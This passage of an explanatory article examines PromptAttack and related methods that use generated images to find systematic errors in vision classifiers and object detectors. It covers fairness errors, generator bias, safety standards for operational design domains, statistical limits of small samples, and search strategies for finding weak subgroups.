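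A prompt that triggers an error therefore doesn't necessarily describe the cause. An engineer who tried to fix the pickup errors by collecting photographs of minivans next to people might collect the wrong pictures. The side views also weaken the paper's explanation of the snowplow errors, since a side view shows that the vehicle has no plow.

Le Coz and colleagues had similar trouble with their generated images of dogs. The viewpoint was sometimes wrong, and the generator added unrequested sunglasses at the beach and umbrellas in the rain. Nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but the cartoon style disappeared when the team replaced "raining" with "snowing" in the prompt. A tester who saw only the classifier's scores might have attributed errors to the rain rather than to the cartoon style.

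Unrequested changes can also distort a variance analysis. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) compared two generators of simple coloured shapes. In one, the drawing style also changed the object's size, with a rough style making it 30% larger and a sketchy style 21% smaller. With this generator, the F-statistic, which measures how strongly an attribute is related to a model's loss, rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. The minivan analysis has the same weakness, because it relates errors to the words in the prompt and not to what the images show.

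Some attributes are hard to control with words. In later work, Boreiko and colleagues set the position and angle of each car directly instead of describing them.

### People mistaken for apes

Metzen and colleagues present their second test as a check for unfair and degrading errors, citing a 2015 incident in which Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. Such an error is harmful even if rare. Metzen told ICCV Daily that a system should also perform well on demographic minorities underrepresented in its training and test data.

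The team tested two MLP-Mixer models, B/16 and the larger L/16, trained on ImageNet21k, a version of ImageNet with many more classes. They measured how often the models ranked the class "ape" above "homo", the class for humans. The prompts combined age, gender, region, hair and background, and the team tested 1,371 of the 12,150 possible subgroups.

When the prompt described only a person, both models scored "homo" above "ape" for practically every image. For old African men with long hair, Mixer-B/16 scored "ape" higher for 25% of 1,000 images and Mixer-L/16 for 3%. Six of the ten highest-ranked subgroups for the larger model, Mixer-L/16, were young Arab women, while six of the smaller model's were old African men. Checking the larger model only on the smaller one's worst subgroups would have missed this difference.

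These figures compare only a model's scores for "homo" and "ape", ignoring all other classes even when they scored higher. If a model gives an image 2% for "ape", 1% for "homo" and 97% for some other class, it classifies the image as that other class, but the image still counts as a person mistaken for an ape. The 25% therefore describes a hypothetical classifier with only two classes, and the real model may have labelled far fewer of these images as apes. ICCV Daily leaves out this restriction when it states that the model "misclassifies 25% of the corresponding samples as apes". The figures do show that, under the same rule, error rates were much higher for some groups than for others.

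PromptAttack also acknowledges that the generated images were relatively similar and did not fully represent old African men with long hair. The error presumably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes. A sample of 1,000 images gives a precise error rate for the people the generator tends to draw, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the group. The paper reports no test on real photographs of people.

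### Errors that the generator can hide

A biased generator can also make a classifier look better than it is. Metzen and colleagues warn that PromptAttack can't find a classifier's errors on a marginalised group if the generator can't draw that group properly. The generator might draw only a stereotype that the classifier recognises, or leave out the features that cause the errors. The group would still count as tested because its description appeared in a prompt. This especially matters for fairness because a group with few photographs in the classifier's training data may also have few in the generator's.

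Generators can also produce rare variants too often. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9 of 100 generated crayfish images, whereas only about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. A classifier's error rate on generated images can therefore differ widely from the rate users would experience, even if it handles each generated image exactly as it would a photograph.

Checking the top-ranked images for false alarms doesn't uncover hidden errors, because the classifier may score very well on a subgroup that the generator draws badly. A fairness test would also need people who know the groups to look at images from subgroups that the classifier appeared to handle well.

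## PromptAttack as a test before deployment

Metzen and colleagues want developers to find errors like the snowplow mistake before they deploy a model. They argue that a model in a safety-critical system, such as an automated car, has to work reasonably well on every subgroup in its operational design domain (ODD) and have no avoidable catastrophic failures, even on rare subgroups. Searching for systematic errors therefore "could become a prerequisite for deployment in many domains".

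Metzen gave ICCV Daily two reasons for testing before deployment: an autonomous system must behave safely in rare situations, and a system should work well for people underrepresented in its data. These reasons call for somewhat different tests. For fairness, the error rate within each group matters, because unfair treatment is no less unfair when the group is small. For safety, the harm an error does also matters. A car that mistakes a minivan for a pickup will probably drive no differently, but a car that overlooks the minivan may hit it. PromptAttack ranks subgroups only by the classifier's probabilities, so experts still have to judge which errors are dangerous.

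The search runs without human guidance, so it is practical to repeat for every new version of a model. Someone still has to check the reported errors for false alarms. Metzen and colleagues say developers can use the images behind an error to retrain the model, but they didn't test this. Their experiments used publicly available models, and they mention no use in a product.

### ODDs in safety standards

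Metzen and colleagues cite a 2018 taxonomy of automated-driving terms by Krzysztof Czarnecki for the idea of an ODD. Stating an ODD also limits what a developer has to prove. For example, a carmaker that restricts an automated system to motorways in daylight has to show that it is safe there, but doesn't have to show that it is safe on a forest track at night. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists two standards for specifying ODDs in automated driving, a British one from 2020 and an international one from 2023. Metzen and colleagues use the term loosely, since their list also includes properties of the object, such as a minivan's colour.

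ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on AI in safety-related vehicle functions. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for it to set detailed requirements that would keep the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, explaining why the AI components are safe enough. Acceptably low risk is a less strict goal than having no avoidable catastrophic failure in any subgroup.

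According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing safety requirements partly on a definition of the possible inputs, which an ODD would provide. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that developers must translate the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component before they apply the guidance. Using PromptAttack also requires such a target, because its definition of a systematic error has no threshold.

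Work on aviation is more specific about coverage. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes two properties that developers must demonstrate under the objectives of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The data must be complete, meaning they span the combinations in the ODD, and representative, meaning they follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. PromptAttack's 3-wise selection partly addresses completeness but doesn't address representativeness. A purple minivan in a foggy garden counts as much as a grey one on a city street, so a tester can't average the scores to estimate how often the model will fail in traffic.

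### What a clean result means

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a model has a problem, but PromptAttack can't rule out problems. If it finds nothing, the result applies only to the listed attributes, the combinations tested, the chosen source class and the images that the generator can produce. The median can also look normal when the model misclassifies a large minority of the images.

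Even for a single tested subgroup, 16 images are too few to show that errors are rare. Suppose the classifier gets all 16 right. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.17$$

The classifier could therefore fail on one such image in six. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 images from the subgroup with no errors. Testing all 18,720 minivan subgroups this way would take about 5.6 million images, and the result would still apply only to generated minivans. Sixteen images per subgroup are enough to rank the subgroups, as Metzen and colleagues do, but not to certify that the classifier is reliable on them.

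The developer who has to pass the test also chooses what goes into it, and can make it easier by leaving fog out of the ODD or choosing a prompt template that produces fewer errors. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) warn that auditors of object detectors can overstate a detector's robustness if they don't disclose their test configurations. If PromptAttack became a condition for deployment, someone other than the developer would need to review the list of attributes. After retraining a model on the failures, a developer should test it on different attribute combinations, because good results on the old ones may show only that the model has learned those cases.

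### How to choose which subgroups to test

Combinatorial testing selects every subgroup before generating any images. Metzen and colleagues also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which uses early results to guide the search. It keeps a population of 25 subgroups, favours those with the highest loss, and creates new ones by changing an attribute at random or mixing two existing subgroups. When it searched for minivans mistaken for pickups, it found slightly more severe failures than combinatorial testing. But the same search was worse at finding police-van and snowplow errors, so a tester would need a separate run for each target class.

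Le Coz and colleagues found a much larger advantage for guided search. They built a dog classifier from an ImageNet model by adding up its probabilities for 119 breeds. Their ODD combined weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, and had 1,032 subgroups after they removed impossible ones such as a sunny night. They generated 50 usable images for every subgroup, which took about 200 hours on one graphics card, and recorded the classifier's accuracy on each subgroup. Because they had results for every subgroup, they could simulate any search strategy and measure how quickly it would have found the worst ones.

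Their best strategy was Bayesian optimisation, in which a simple statistical model predicts the accuracy of the subgroups not yet tested:

1. Test ten subgroups chosen at random.
2. Fit the model to the results so far.
3. Test the subgroup that the model considers most likely to be worse than any found so far.
4. Add the result and return to step 2.

This method found all 103 subgroups in the worst tenth after testing about 300 subgroups, according to a caption in the paper, or about 40% of all subgroups (roughly 410), according to the text. Random selection would have found only 30% to 40% of the worst subgroups by then. A genetic algorithm similar to the one Metzen's team tried came second, and combinatorial testing did little better than random selection.

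That last result counts less against combinatorial testing than it may seem, because the method doesn't use the classifier's results. One would therefore expect it to find about as many bad subgroups as a random sample of the same size. Its advantage, which Le Coz and colleagues didn't measure, is that it is guaranteed to test every pair or triple of attribute values.

One of the comparisons in Metzen et al. also seems to be mislabelled. They report that 3-wise testing selected 61 subgroups, but it would need at least 168, because 8 colours, 7 locations and 3 viewpoints form 168 triples and each subgroup covers only one of them. A set of 61 could cover all pairs, since no two attributes form more than 8 × 7 = 56 pairs. The comparison at 61 subgroups therefore can't show how real 3-wise testing would have done.

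The dogs may also have been an easy case for guided search. Its statistical model was Lasso, a form of linear regression, which here gave each attribute value the same effect in every combination. Since this worked so well, the dog classifier's failures probably came mostly from attributes that each lowered accuracy on their own. The snowplow error looks different, because changing one attribute at a time hardly ever caused it. A linear model fitted only to those single changes would have given little indication that the full combination was worth testing. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a subgroup that is difficult for different reasons than the others.

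A fixed selection is also easier to reuse. One set of images was enough for all five vehicle classifiers and all twelve scores, whereas a separate guided search for each combination of classifier and score would require 60 searches.

For a modest ODD, a tester may be able to test every subgroup. Le Coz and colleagues produced about 258 usable images an hour. At that speed, a complete test of the minivan ODD with 16 images per subgroup would take 48 days on one card, or about a day on 48 cards. With two more attributes of six values each, it would take almost five years on one card. For an ODD of that size, it would make sense to run a combinatorial test first and then use its results to start a guided search.

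### Generated or real images

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues accept testing by ODD attributes but object to generating the images. Generated images differ from the photographs a model will handle, and this domain shift could bias the results. The minivan test gives some support to this concern, since ConvNeXt-B made the snowplow error far more often on real images than on generated ones.

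Their method uses CLIP to label each person in existing photographs with attributes from the ODD, such as age or clothing colour. A search algorithm then looks for groups, defined by one or two attributes, on which the tested model does unusually badly.

CLIP makes mistakes, which tend to hide weaknesses because they mix people from different groups. The team therefore checked 60 images per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the error rates. Suppose a detector misses a share $m_1$ of the people whom CLIP labels as wearing a hat and $m_0$ of the others. If a share $a$ of the "hat" labels and a share $b$ of the "no hat" labels are right, the corrected miss rate for people with hats is

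$$\frac{b\,m_1 - (1-a)\,m_0}{a + b - 1}$$

For example, if the miss rates are 30% and 10%, and the labels are right 70% and 90% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.27 − 0.03) / 0.6 = 40%. The formula assumes that the detector does equally well on people whether or not CLIP labels them correctly, which the team found isn't always true.

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked the correction on celebrity portraits that already had reliable labels. The tested model, a vision transformer, failed to recognise about 6% of the faces as people, often because it labelled the picture as an object when the person wore a hat. For people with hats and no beard, the true miss rate was 51%. The uncorrected estimate was 33% and the corrected one was 69%. They consider an overestimate the safer mistake.

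The main tests used pedestrians in two collections of street scenes, BDD100K and Cityscapes, and one of railway scenes. On BDD100K, a detector missed an estimated 22% of pedestrians in the worst reported group, compared with 5.7% overall. For a second model, tested on Cityscapes, the figures were 10.5% and 1.5%. Partly hidden pedestrians and people with dark skin or dark clothing appeared repeatedly among the weak groups in both. In the railway scenes, the main weakness was related to age. The finding about skin colour is less certain for Cityscapes, because a manual check found that only about 55% of the pedestrians CLIP labelled as dark-skinned had dark skin.

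These weaknesses occur on real pictures, which PromptAttack can't show by itself. But each of the worst groups contained at least 8% of the pedestrians, and the search settings excluded any group smaller than 1%. The team also left out pedestrians who appeared very small, because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may not cover the whole ODD. The rarest subgroups, which PromptAttack is meant to find, may be missing from the test set altogether.

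Photographs are the better evidence for subgroups that have enough of them, and generated images can extend the test to rarer subgroups. Testers could also compare a model's error rates on photographs and generated images of the common subgroups. If the rates differ greatly, that would be a reason to distrust the generated images of rare subgroups as well.

### What words cannot specify

Some subgroups are hard to put into words, such as images that share a geometric layout. A prompt can specify a rear view, but it can't reliably place a car two metres to the left and turn it by 50 degrees. Metzen and colleagues suggest that future versions could give the generator a scene layout as well as text.

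Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, showed how badly prompts control such details. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background. The angle varied from picture to picture, parts of the car were outside the frame, and the colours of car and background got mixed up. SCROD avoids these problems by building the picture in stages:

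1. Cut a car out of a photograph.
2. Trace its edges and have a generator redraw it in the chosen colour.
3. Use a model that predicts how an object looks from other sides to turn the car to an exact angle.
4. Set its size and position.
5. Have a generator fill in the surroundings from a text prompt.

The object detector FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images. After the team turned the car by 10 degrees, FCOS recognised it as a car in all 16. PromptAttack's minivan test, with only four viewpoints, could easily miss an error that depends on such a small change in angle. However, the 16 images show the same generated car against different backgrounds, so they are closer to one example than to 16 independent ones. Turning the car also meant redrawing it, so more than its angle may have changed.

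SCROD handles only one car, in the centre of the picture. For the 2024 successor, Boreiko and colleagues start from an overhead plan of the road. They place several cars on it, calculate how each would look to a camera at street level, and have a generator fill in the rest of the scene while keeping to the shape of the road. They created 1,200 two-car scenes this way, with nine images of each scene, and tested several detectors on them.

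The detector with the best results on COCO, a standard benchmark of real photographs, did worse on these scenes than two others:

| Detector | Average precision on COCO (higher is better) | Score on generated scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 72.0 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 70.6 | 17.6 |
| FasterRCNN2 | 67.4 | 11.2 |

The score for a scene is 100% minus the detector's median confidence that the car is there, so a detector that finds every car with 70% confidence gets a score of 30 even though it has missed none. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values, so some of the reversal may reflect YOLOv5x6's lower confidence rather than more missed cars. Image size may also contribute, because YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, while the example scenes in the paper are at most 512 pixels wide.
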